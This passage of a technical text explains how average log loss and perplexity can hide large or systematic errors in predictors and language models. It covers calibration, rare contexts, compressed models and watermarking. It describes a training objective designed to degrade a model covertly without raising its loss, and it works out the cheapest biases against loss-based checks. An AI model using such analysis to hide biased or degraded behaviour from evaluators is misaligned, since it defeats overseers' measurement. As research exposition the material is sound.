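Recalibration replaces each report with a better number without changing the model. The best rule replaces s with the frequency c, which removes the calibration part of the excess but not the grouping part. A rule that never reverses the order of two reports also preserves the ranking of cases, though it may create ties.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image and text classifiers of the time were usually overconfident. They sorted forecasts into bins by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. This average, called the expected calibration error, was typically between 4 and 10%. As one image classifier trained, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss rose. Once the network classified nearly all its training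 images correctly, it could still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, which made its probabilities worse on new images.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling often calibrated such networks best. The method divides all of a model's logits by a single number, the temperature T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. On a yes/no question, this divides the log-odds by T. Forecasts become less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1.

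If a model's log-odds are all 1.5 times too large, a temperature of 1.5 corrects every forecast, with these savings:

| Original report | Report after scaling | Reduction in expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.7% | 0.002 |
| 90% | 81.2% | 0.035 |
| 99% | 95.5% | 0.033 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.014 |

With this much overconfidence, wrong answers are ten times as likely as a report of 99.9% implies, but correcting it lowers log loss less than half as much as correcting the 90% reports does.

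*I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) describes a method that combines several pieces of evidence into a probability. It reports that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 in a compliance task reduced log loss from 0.257 to 0.170 while accuracy stayed at 98.5%, so the model had been underconfident. The expected calibration error fell from 18.3% to 13.1%. By the 2δ² rule, an average calibration error of 13.1 points accounts for at least 0.034 of the remaining 0.170 nats.

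Correcting predicted probabilities within subgroups can lower log loss much more than correcting them as a whole. *MCGrad* (2025) tests a method that uses the input features to look for miscalibrated subgroups and adjust their predicted probabilities. It lowered log loss by an average of 10.4% across 11 datasets. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that uses only the predicted probabilities, gave the best overall calibration but changed log loss negligibly. We would expect these results if most of the removable loss was in the grouping part. The predictors tested were not language models.

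*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares temperature changes with fine-tuning. It measures how far the models' sampled answers were from a target distribution, not their log loss. For ten of twelve models, both fine-tuned versions came closer to the target than the unmodified model did, even when the best temperature for the unmodified model was chosen for each prompt after the fact. The exceptions were the two smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B. Changing the temperature can only flatten or sharpen the probabilities a model already assigns, and most of the models produced many invalid answers at temperatures above 1.5.

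*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds that a temperature fitted on one dataset works poorly on others, which is a bigger problem for language models than for classifiers built for one task. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models reasoning step by step were underconfident on a set of school maths problems and overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems. A temperature that corrected calibration on one set would worsen calibration on the other.

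Pooling such datasets can hide both errors. Suppose a model assigns 80% to its answer on every question in two equally large sets, but is right 90% of the time on one and 70% on the other. It is perfectly calibrated on the combined data, so the best single temperature is 1 and recalibrating on that data doesn't reduce log loss. Correcting the two sets separately would reduce average log loss by 0.032 nats.

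## Why can a large error vanish from the average loss?

A predictor's average loss covers every question it answers, so large errors can be hard to see in it. Some add almost nothing to the average because they occur on questions that rarely come up. Others add a little, but not enough to distinguish from chance variation.

### Errors in rare contexts

A context is the information a predictor has when it makes a forecast, such as the morning sky or the text so far. If context x comes up with frequency w(x), the average excess log loss is

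Σ w(x) KL(p‖q in context x)

Suppose that in one context out of 10,000 the right answer is certain, but the predictor gives it only 5%. This error adds 3.0 nats to the loss each time it occurs, but only 0.0003 nats to the average. If every question were a fair coin flip, predicting heads with 48.8% probability each time would raise the average loss by about the same amount.

The same sum shows how large an error can be when the average excess loss is low. Suppose the average excess is 0.01 nats, and all of it comes from one kind of context in which the right answer is certain.

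| Share of contexts affected | Excess in each (nats) | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ |

In the last row, the average loss no longer puts any practical limit on the size of the error. An error in a rare context adds little to the average even if the forecast there is entirely wrong, whereas blending a little nonsense into every forecast adds little because each forecast stays nearly right.

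A small share of the data can still be a large number of examples. In ten trillion tokens of training data, a context that occurs once every 10,000 tokens appears about a billion times, which is plenty for a language model to learn from. A rare context's low weight in the average loss matters most when the model can't fit everything or when training stops early, because improvements in common contexts lower the average faster.

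A question that never arises in training has a weight of zero in the average loss. For example, a town's weather records may contain no days after a volcanic eruption. Two predictors could agree on every day in the records, disagree completely about the weather after an eruption, and still have the same loss. More records of the same kind would not change this. Their forecasts for days after an eruption depend on how each predictor's design and training extend the patterns from other days.

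Users may also ask questions in different proportions from the training data. If no question is more than M times as common in use as in training, the average excess loss in use is at most M times the average in training. If M is 100, an average excess of 0.001 nats in training means at most 0.1 nats in use. If users ask questions that training leaves out, no finite M exists and the bound no longer holds. This is one reason the share of training questions that concern safety matters.

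### How many observations reveal an error

Even in a common context, researchers measure the loss on a limited sample, and chance affects the result. Take a fair coin, a correct forecast of 50% for heads and a distorted forecast of 45%. Each time the coin lands heads, the evidence for the correct forecast grows by ln(0.50/0.45), or 0.105 nats. Each time it lands tails, the evidence shrinks by 0.095 nats. The average gain per toss is the excess log loss D of the distorted forecast, here 0.0050 nats. Someone who starts out undecided and wants odds of 20 to 1 needs ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of evidence. That takes about

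n ≈ ln(20)/D

observations, or some 600 tosses.

| Correct probability | Reported probability | Excess D (nats) | Observations, ln(20)/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.144 | 21 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.020 | 150 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.0050 | 600 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.0002 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0095 | 320 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0059 | 510 |

The formula gives the point at which the evidence reaches 20 to 1 on average, but luck can delay it. After 600 tosses of the coin, the evidence has a standard deviation of about 2.4 nats, so the distorted forecast still has an 11% chance of having the lower total loss. It takes about 2,100 tosses to have a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

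The formula is less reliable for rare events. The last row describes the earlier forecaster who understates the chance of a violent storm. There is a 60% chance that no storm comes in 510 days, in which case her total loss is half a nat lower than the correct forecast's. The first storm would usually be enough to reveal her error, since it adds 6.9 nats more to her loss than to the correct forecast's. But it takes about 3,000 days of scoring, or more than eight years, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Evidence that a forecaster overstates a risk builds up more steadily. A forecaster who reports 1% for a risk of 0.01% falls behind the correct forecast by about 0.01 nats every day nothing happens, and after 300 such days the odds against her forecast are 20 to 1.

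These numbers include only observations from the relevant context. If one in 10,000 of a predictor's questions is about the coin, it takes six million questions to get 600 tosses.

They also assume that somebody already suspects this error. A researcher who checks 1,000 kinds of question, each with 600 outcomes and a correct forecast of 50%, will find about 14 whose frequencies are off by five points or more by chance. She can compensate by requiring stronger evidence. Raising the required odds from 20:1 to 20,000:1 increases the number of tosses only to about 2,000, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the odds.

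### Comparing two models on the same text

The formula works only if researchers score both forecasts on the same outcomes. If they score each model on a different set of texts, they need far more data to compare the average losses.

Suppose a language model's loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Most of this variation comes from the text. Any model's loss might be 10 nats on an unexpected surname and almost zero on the word after "United States of". If two separate sets have n tokens each, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of 2√(2/n) nats. Each set needs about 1.3 million tokens for an excess of 0.005 nats to equal two standard errors.

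When both models are scored on the same tokens, the surname gives both a large loss, most of which cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If one model has the correct probabilities p and the other has slightly wrong probabilities q, the difference on a single token is ln(p/q). Its variance is about Σ δᵢ²/pᵢ, which is twice the excess D by the quadratic formula for small shifts. With D at 0.005 nats, the standard deviation is 0.1 nats instead of 2, and about 1,600 tokens are enough. For an excess a tenth as large, comparing the models on the same text takes 16,000 tokens, while comparing separate averages takes 128 million. Both figures are too low because they assume that tokens are independent, and neighbouring tokens in real text are correlated.

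### One wrong bit in a long string

Dividing the total log loss by the length of a text can hide an error even when the text is in the test set. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model can make a confident mistake while its log-perplexity, or average log loss per token, is close to zero. The model in the proof has to repeat a string of zeros and ones, and it always chooses the bit to which it gives the higher probability. The proof covers transformers, the design behind most language models, as long as their method of encoding positions meets a technical condition, which most commonly used methods do.

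The proof takes a string that the model copies correctly and confidently at any length, and flips one of its bits. Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025 that a transformer of this kind gives nearly the same probabilities after two inputs if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions. One bit is a small enough share of a very long string, so the model outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. Its loss on that bit is high but finite, because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. As the string gets longer, that loss is averaged over more bits, so the average loss gets arbitrarily close to the average for the original string, which is near zero if the model copies that string with near certainty.

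For example, if a model gives the flipped bit in a 10,000-bit string a probability of one in a million, its loss on that bit is 13.8 nats. This adds only 0.0014 nats to the average loss per bit. But the total loss is still at least 13.8 nats, which means the model gave the correct copy a probability of at most one in a million.

Veličković and colleagues tested this with strings of all zeros and strings of zeros ending in a single 1. They used a small transformer they had trained to copy up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings got longer, the log-perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer together, while the probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

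The mistake comes from the architecture, because a model that can't tell two long strings apart will copy one of them wrongly under any training objective. But Veličković and colleagues show that the training signal from the wrongly copied string shrinks to zero as the strings get longer, because the gradient, like the loss, is averaged over the bits.

### Accuracy and confidence

Fang, Wang and colleagues, whose work on long texts is discussed below, attribute this kind of failure to averaging. Veličković and colleagues argue that log loss has another problem, even with a single yes/no question. They consider a model that is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its expected log loss is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). Three such models might compare as follows.

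| Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss (nats) | Log loss after recalibration (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.551 | 0.325 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.699 | 0.423 |
| 77% | 80% | 0.542 | 0.539 |

The least accurate model has the lowest loss because its confidence is nearly right. Veličković and colleagues see this as a reason not to choose models by perplexity. Choosing by loss is a problem for a user who acts only on the most probable answer, but the third model is the best of the three for a user who relies on the probabilities without recalibrating them. After recalibration, the order of the losses matches the order of the accuracies (last column), so the conflict between loss and accuracy in this example comes entirely from the calibration part of the excess.

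To see how often the conflict occurs in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to compute parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, lower log-perplexity went with better predictions (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the copy that made the best predictions had one of the worst log-perplexities. That copy was also one of the most confident.

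Strings of 128 bits had zero weight in training, so a low training loss did not guarantee good predictions on them. When the researchers scored these strings, log loss heavily penalised the confident mistakes, so the experiment does not show an error that log loss missed. Log loss failed only as a stand-in for accuracy, and only outside the range of lengths used in training. The copies also come from one training run of one small model, so the correlations are little evidence of how common such reversals are in general.

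### Words that depend on distant text

Developers often report a model's perplexity on long documents as evidence that it can handle them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that perplexity didn't match the performance of three long-context models on most tasks, such as answering questions and writing summaries. LLaMA2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to theirs. Most words in a document are predictable from the few sentences before them, so a model can score well without using anything further back.

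In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much distant text helps a language model predict each token. They computed the token's log probability given all the preceding text, then subtracted its log probability given only the most recent part. In a collection of government reports, the difference exceeded 2 nats for fewer than 10% of tokens, meaning the distant text made those tokens more than seven times as probable. For most tokens, the difference was below 0.5 nats.

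Fang and colleagues had models find a line in a long list and repeat a number from it, and measured perplexity on the number separately from the other words of the answer. As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely followed accuracy, while perplexity on the other words was almost unrelated to it. They then built LongPPL, a measure for ordinary text that averages only over key tokens. A token is key if the distant text raises its log probability by more than 2 nats and a strong model then gives it a probability of at least e⁻², or about 14%. The second condition removes words that are hard to predict with any amount of context.

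They computed both measures on 50 government reports for a range of models and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A useful measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on key tokens | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

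Log loss on the relevant words therefore contained the information, but averaging over all words hid it. If one token in 200 depends on distant text and a model's loss is 3 nats higher on each of those tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.015 nats. Small differences in style or vocabulary could easily outweigh that increase.

Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suspect that training has the same weakness because it weights every token equally. Fang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. After 100 steps of further training on books, a Llama-2-7B model found the right line in 46% of cases with this weighting, compared with 24% with ordinary training. On LongBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, the gains for this model ranged from −0.3 to 2.6 points across several set-ups.

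With the new weights, a model can minimize the loss by giving incorrect probabilities. A weight that depends only on the context doesn't move the minimum, but Fang and colleagues' weight also depends on which token occurred. It is the ratio of that token's probability with the distant text to its probability without it, capped at 5. Suppose A and B are equally likely given the whole document, but A has a probability of 10% and B 90% given only the recent text. The weights are then 5 for A and 0.56 for B. With these weights held fixed, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives A 90%, although the correct probability is 50%. The weighted loss is therefore no longer a proper score. LongPPL has the same problem, because its selection of tokens also depends on which tokens occurred.

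Later work supports both the criticism and the remedy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity predicts performance well on short texts and much less well on long ones, and that refined measures such as LongPPL restore the connection. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) examined a method that rescales the position numbers inside a model so it can read longer texts. On an arithmetic task with 8,192 tokens of context, twice the length Llama-2-7B was trained for, the method cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but the lower perplexity did not reliably mean that the model could do long-context arithmetic.

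### Whether the difference falls on the right words

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* which words produce a difference in perplexity when the overall result is correct. They gave four open models (three to seven billion parameters) pairs of prompts that differed in one or a few pivotal words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They counted a model as accurate if it gave the correct prompt the lower perplexity. They then compared the two prompts token by token and calculated how much of the difference came from the pivotal words.

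One check used strings of nonsense in which one version contained a single real word, and most of the difference fell on that word. In the tasks on pronouns, on whether a noun is animate and on stereotypes, the pivotal words explained at most about half of the difference. High accuracy did not go with a high share of the difference on those words. For sentences that differed in whether they were ambiguous, the result depended on the measure. The pivotal words' plain share was lower than expected, but they stood out clearly from a typical token and sometimes accounted for the whole difference. Full stops also contributed, most clearly in the stereotype task.

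Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones. But part of the result could arise because changing a word also changes the correct probabilities of the words after it. Even a perfect predictor would therefore show differences outside the pivotal words, and nobody knows how large those differences should be. Prins and colleagues also note that a stereotype may depend on the meaning of a whole sentence rather than on one noun. Their method does show that the same total difference in loss can come from quite different words, which can't be identified from the total alone.

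### Compressed models whose perplexity barely moved

Compression offers a more direct test, because researchers can compare a model with a slightly damaged copy of itself. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) pruned the Vicuna chatbots by setting a share of their weights to zero. Perplexity did not vary significantly until they had removed 45 to 60% of the weights. On trivia questions, however, the pruned models stayed within 5% of the original's performance only up to the removal of about 20 to 25% of the weights, and no longer did so at 30 to 35%. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 lowered performance on the same questions by about 8 to 10%.

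The compressed models still wrote fluent text, but with wrong facts. Even with at least half their weights gone, they could summarise text and answer questions from documents they were given. The average loss weights errors by how often they occur, which would explain this pattern. The names and dates that answer trivia questions make up a small share of the tokens in ordinary text, so losing many such facts adds little to the average, while losing the ability to write grammatical sentences would affect almost every token.

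*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested four pruning methods and three quantization methods, which store weights less precisely, on Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 tuned to follow instructions. Pruning made the models less accurate and more biased on questions designed to reveal social bias, while quantization mostly left both accuracy and bias unchanged. Heavy pruning with one method brought the toxicity score close to zero, but only because the output was no longer language.

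Their results also support the use of perplexity. In a paired test, which compares the original and pruned models on the same items, all four pruning methods significantly raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity once they had removed 30% of the weights. The models' behaviour began to deviate strongly at around 40%. Jaiswal and colleagues used different models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but a change that looks negligible on a graph of averages may be clear when the models are compared on the same text.

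*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that, for compressed financial models, perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification tasks but not for questions that require calculation. GPTQ, a method of storing weights less precisely, had better perplexity than a rival method, AWQ, but did consistently worse on the numerical questions. Wanda, a pruning method, preserved much more classification performance than numerical performance, and a single perplexity figure cannot capture that difference.

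*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compared the internal activity of an original model with that of its compressed copies. Duan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. The same autoencoder was applied to every model on identical tokens, so differences in the text could not affect the comparison. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the copy had a correlation above 0.9 with its activity in the original.

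| Bits per weight in Gemma-2-2B | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features had degraded. With a longer context for each prediction, it also improved at 6 bits. Degraded features don't necessarily make predictions worse, because a model can compute the same probabilities in different ways. But they matter to researchers who study the original model's features and apply their findings to the compressed one.

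Averages of other quantities can also hide changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study in which Hua and colleagues evaluated 50 compressed models on 13 tests of social bias. Up to 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased, while the average bias scores changed by less than 2%. Answers the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch.

Those changes cancelled, as opposite flips do in accuracy. A single model's excess log loss can't cancel this way, because KL divergence is never negative, but the difference between two models' losses can. If one model reports 60% for a fair coin and its compressed copy reports 40%, each has an excess loss of 0.020 nats and their average losses are equal, although the forecasts are 20 percentage points apart. Comparing the losses toss by toss would show the change, because they differ by 0.41 nats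 each time.

The two models could not have differed so much if both had been close to the minimum. By the 2δ² rule, two models that each have an average excess of 0.001 nats on yes/no questions differ by at most 4.5 percentage points on average. An unchanged perplexity is therefore much better evidence that two models make similar predictions when both are near the minimum than when both are far above it.

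### Models near a known minimum

Most of the language models in these experiments were far from any identifiable minimum loss. In Duan's result, rounding the original Gemma model's weights improved perplexity by 5.6%, or 0.058 nats per token. Rounding could not have improved a model already at the minimum, so unless the gain was a fluke of the sample, the original model was at least 0.058 nats per token above the lowest achievable loss on the text. The experiments therefore show that models with similar, imperfect losses can behave differently, but not how much the behaviour of two models near the minimum could differ.

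Researchers can test that question with artificial data, because they know the rules that generate the data and can compute the correct probabilities. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes small transformers trained on tasks for which the exact Bayesian posterior is known. One task is to rule out possible one-to-one matchings, and another is to track a hidden state from noisy signals. The transformers' uncertainty matched the posterior's almost perfectly, and a direct KL divergence check confirmed that the full distributions matched too. Simpler networks of comparable size did not match the posterior this well. On questions from the training distribution, a very low excess loss did mean the predictions were close to the posterior, as the theory requires.

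In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied what else can vary at that point. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar and trained transformers to fill in a missing word. The lowest achievable loss was 3.196 nats. A model trained normally reached 3.204. Another reached 3.206 when trained with a second objective, which was intended to make it worse at later tasks without raising its loss. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to identify hidden grammatical categories.

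| Model | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The harmful objective lowered accuracy by about 7 points while raising the loss by 0.002 nats. The last row uses the correct probabilities in place of a model's internal activity, and its results are the worst even though its loss is the lowest possible. Performance on the later tasks therefore depended on how a model represented the sentences, which its predictions do not determine. In normal training on three kinds of artificial data, larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher on later tasks than smaller models with almost the same loss.

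The differences appeared in a new task, after further training of a classifier, not in the word predictions that the loss had scored. Those predictions could differ only slightly on average, because their average excess loss was about 0.01 nats. Liu and colleagues noted that reaching an excess this small with real, large-scale data still took too much computation.

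## Which systematic biases cost least?

A predictor whose log loss is close to the minimum can make only small errors on average, but those errors can all be in the same direction. A forecaster could put the damage from every storm a little too high, or the chance that each new medicine works a little too low. To measure such a bias, we can give each outcome a number f, such as the cost of the damage, and compare the average of f under the forecast with its average under the correct probabilities. Many forecasts shift that average by the same amount, Δ, but some add much more log loss than others. The forecast that adds the least determines how large the bias can be for a given excess log loss.

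### The cheapest way to shift an average

In the earlier storm example, damage can be nil, slight, serious or catastrophic, each with a correct probability of 25%. If these outcomes cost 0, 1, 2 and 3 million dollars, the correct average is $1.5 million. A forecaster could raise her forecast average to $1.8 million by moving 15 percentage points from "nil" to "serious", which adds 0.112 nats to her expected log loss. Moving ten points from "nil" to "catastrophic" raises the average by the same amount but adds only 0.044 nats, as calculated earlier. Changing all four probabilities can add even less for the same average.

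Let m be the correct average. The forecast has to meet two conditions: its probabilities sum to 1, and its average is m + Δ. Raising qᵢ lowers the expected log loss at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ. At the cheapest forecast, no small transfer of probability that respects both conditions can lower the loss further. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, this requires

pᵢ/qᵢ = a + β(fᵢ − m − Δ)

for some constants a and β. Multiplying both sides by qᵢ and adding over all outcomes gives 1 on the left and a on the right, because fᵢ − m − Δ averages zero under q. So a is 1, and

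qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 + β(fᵢ − m − Δ))

The probabilities must sum to 1, which determines β. It is negative when the shift is upwards, and about −0.247 in the example.

| Damage | Cost (millions) | Correct probability | Cheapest forecast with an average of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nil | 0 | 25% | 17.3% |
| Slight | 1 | 25% | 20.9% |
| Serious | 2 | 25% | 26.3% |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 25% | 35.5% |

The excess log loss is Σ pᵢ ln(1 + β(fᵢ − m − Δ)), here 0.0365 nats. Shekhar and Agrawal (2026), in *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints*, show that the lowest possible excess log loss is the largest value this sum can take as β varies, provided 1 + β(fᵢ − m − Δ) never becomes negative. A computer therefore has to search only over β instead of over all possible forecasts. Shekhar and Agrawal credit Honda and Takemura with deriving the result in 2010 for one quantity between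 0 and 1, and extend it to several quantities at once.

For small shifts the price has a simpler form. Since 1/(1 + x) is about 1 − x for small x, the cheapest forecast is about pᵢ(1 − β(fᵢ − m)). This changes the average by −βσ², where σ² is the variance of f under the correct probabilities, so β must be about −Δ/σ². The relative error in each probability is then Δ(fᵢ − m)/σ², and half the average square of these errors is

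price ≈ Δ²/(2σ²)

The variance in the example is 1.25, which gives 0.036 nats. Shifting the average of f by a tenth of its standard deviation adds about 0.005 nats, whether f counts dollars, deaths or "yes" answers, as long as f's most extreme values are not too far from the rest.

### Halving the bias quarters the price

The bias is proportional to Δ and the excess log loss to Δ², so a smaller bias adds less loss per unit of bias. An excess loss of ε nats allows a shift of about √(2ε) standard deviations.

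| Excess log loss (nats) | Largest shift in the average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 |

Training that cuts the excess a hundredfold cuts the largest possible shift only tenfold.

Suppose a forecaster answers 10,000 yes/no questions that each have a 50% chance of "yes", and reports 52% for each. This bias raises her expected log loss by an average of 0.0008 nats per question, however many questions she answers, but her forecasts now imply 5,200 "yes" answers instead of 5,000. The total excess grows with the number of forecasts and reaches 8 nats here, so someone who has the correct forecasts could detect the bias after enough outcomes.

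If she instead reported 52% or 48% at random, her expected log loss would be the same, but the errors would mostly cancel. The implied number of "yes" answers would typically be off by about 2, not 200. Log loss adds up squared errors, so their direction doesn't affect it. Concentrating all 8 nats in one large error on a single even question would move that forecast almost to 100% but raise the implied total by less than half an answer.

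The variance in the price formula also determines which questions leave the most room.

| Correct probability of "yes" | Shift towards "no" that adds 0.001 nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 1.4 points |
| 99% | 0.5 points |
| 99.9% | 0.2 points |
| 100% | 0.1 points |

In the last row the variance is zero, so the quadratic formula doesn't apply. Taking a small probability ε away from a certain answer adds about ε nats, so the added loss is proportional to the error, not its square. A shift of 0.1 percentage points adds 0.001 nats when the answer is certain and 0.000002 nats when the odds are even, a 500-fold difference.

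Across many yes/no questions, a bias that raises the expected number of "yes" answers by a given amount adds the least log loss when the marginal loss is the same on every question. For a small shift δ from the correct probability p, the marginal loss is about δ/(p(1 − p)), so each δ should be proportional to p(1 − p). This is roughly the same step in log-odds on every question, which hardly changes probabilities near 0 or 1. A predictor could therefore state well-established facts almost correctly and still overstate the probability of "yes" on every question that the evidence leaves open.

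### Watermarks as a deliberate bias

Developers of language models deliberately add such a bias when they watermark text so that software can later recognise it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks a token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a constant to the logit of every green token. The lists change from step to step, so the scheme does not favour particular words throughout a text.

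If f is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, the scheme has the form of the shift that raises expected log loss least, because it multiplies all green probabilities by one factor and all red ones by another. Suppose the two lists are equally likely before the change and the constant is 0.5. The green share then rises from 50% to 62%, and if the original probabilities were correct, expected log loss rises by 0.031 nats. With other splits between green and red, the increase is smaller or almost the same. An ordinary test of the model would not show this increase, because the scheme changes how the program samples text and does not change the model.

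Anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens. Two hundred words are about 267 tokens. Without a watermark, about 134 of them would be green, with a standard deviation of 8. With the watermark, the expected number is 166, four standard deviations higher. A writer who knows nothing of the lists would produce at least that many green tokens only about 3 times in 100,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested stronger versions on OPT-1.3B, an open model. For each setting, they used about 500 texts of 200 tokens and a detection threshold of four standard deviations. The middle columns below are calculated for evenly split lists.

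| Constant added to green logits | Green share | Price per token (nats) | Texts Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.031 | not tested |
| 1 | 73% | 0.120 | 76.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.434 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 1.81 | 99.6% |

If every split had been even, detection with a constant of 1 would have missed only about 0.2% of the texts. It missed 23%, because the bias has little effect on the many tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. After "Barack", nearly all the probability is on "Obama", and adding 1 to the other logits hardly changes that. The same limit appears with a constant of 2, where the texts averaged 159.5 green tokens rather than the 176 that even splits would give. The texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect were all in the bottom quarter on a measure of how widely the model spread its probability. They tended to be memorised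 passages or text that followed a template, such as dates and times.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" measures text quality by perplexity under a larger model, which is a different quantity from excess log loss. The watermark adds a constant to the logits of a random "green" half of the vocabulary. When all tokens are equally likely under the original distribution, favouring the green half leaves the perplexity unchanged, so a test of how natural the output looks can miss the bias entirely. The altered probabilities still have a higher log loss on ordinary text, by 0.031 nats per token when the constant is 0.5.

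Google DeepMind's system, SynthID-Text, has been in use since 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that it preserves text quality and, like the green-list scheme, changes only the sampling. It picks each token by a knockout tournament. The candidates come from the model's own distribution, a secret key gives them scores, and higher-scoring candidates tend to win (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, 2025). The default is 30 rounds with two candidates per match. Running this tournament directly would require about a billion candidates, but the program can instead reweight the probabilities 30 times in succession (*Flip, Don't Shuffle*, 2026).

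Suppose the key gives half the probability a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The winner of a match scores 0 only if both candidates do, so 75% of winners score 1. Under any one key, a round is therefore equivalent to adding 1.1 to the logits of the tokens that score 1. Averaged over all the ways the key could have assigned the scores, however, each token keeps its original probability. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls watermarks unbiased if they sample from the original distribution in this averaged sense, and classes the green-list scheme as biased.

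Keeping the key secret does not fully hide the watermark, because the key stays fixed and the same context therefore favours the same tokens every time. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) applied a statistical test designed for red and green lists to Gemma-7B with SynthID-Text switched on, and found clear evidence of a watermark in a typical run. However, the test had to look for a particular kind of pattern.

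Anthropic has adopted a version of the same system for new Claude models, where it marks texts longer than 200 tokens, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* Anthropic says the watermark relies on "low-stakes" word choices and has no practical effect on quality, according to *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026). In Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response*, Alexander Cui of GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors, says he thinks quality falls slightly, though most users are unlikely to notice. Neither side gives a measurement in these articles. Business Standard's *Claude AI Watermark* adds Anthropic's warning that very short passages may not carry a reliable signal. One would expect this, because the bias at each word is small.

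### Averages that depend on extreme outcomes

The quadratic estimate of the added loss assumes that no value of f is very far from the others. Suppose a town's annual flood damage is equally likely to be $9 million or $11 million, with an average of $10 million and a standard deviation of $1 million. To raise the average to $11 million using only these two values, a forecaster would have to call $11 million certain, which makes her expected loss infinite. If she instead gives a 1.1% chance to a $100 million flood that never happens, she gets the same average and adds only 0.011 nats to her expected loss. If that flood would cost $10 billion, the added loss falls to 0.0001 nats.

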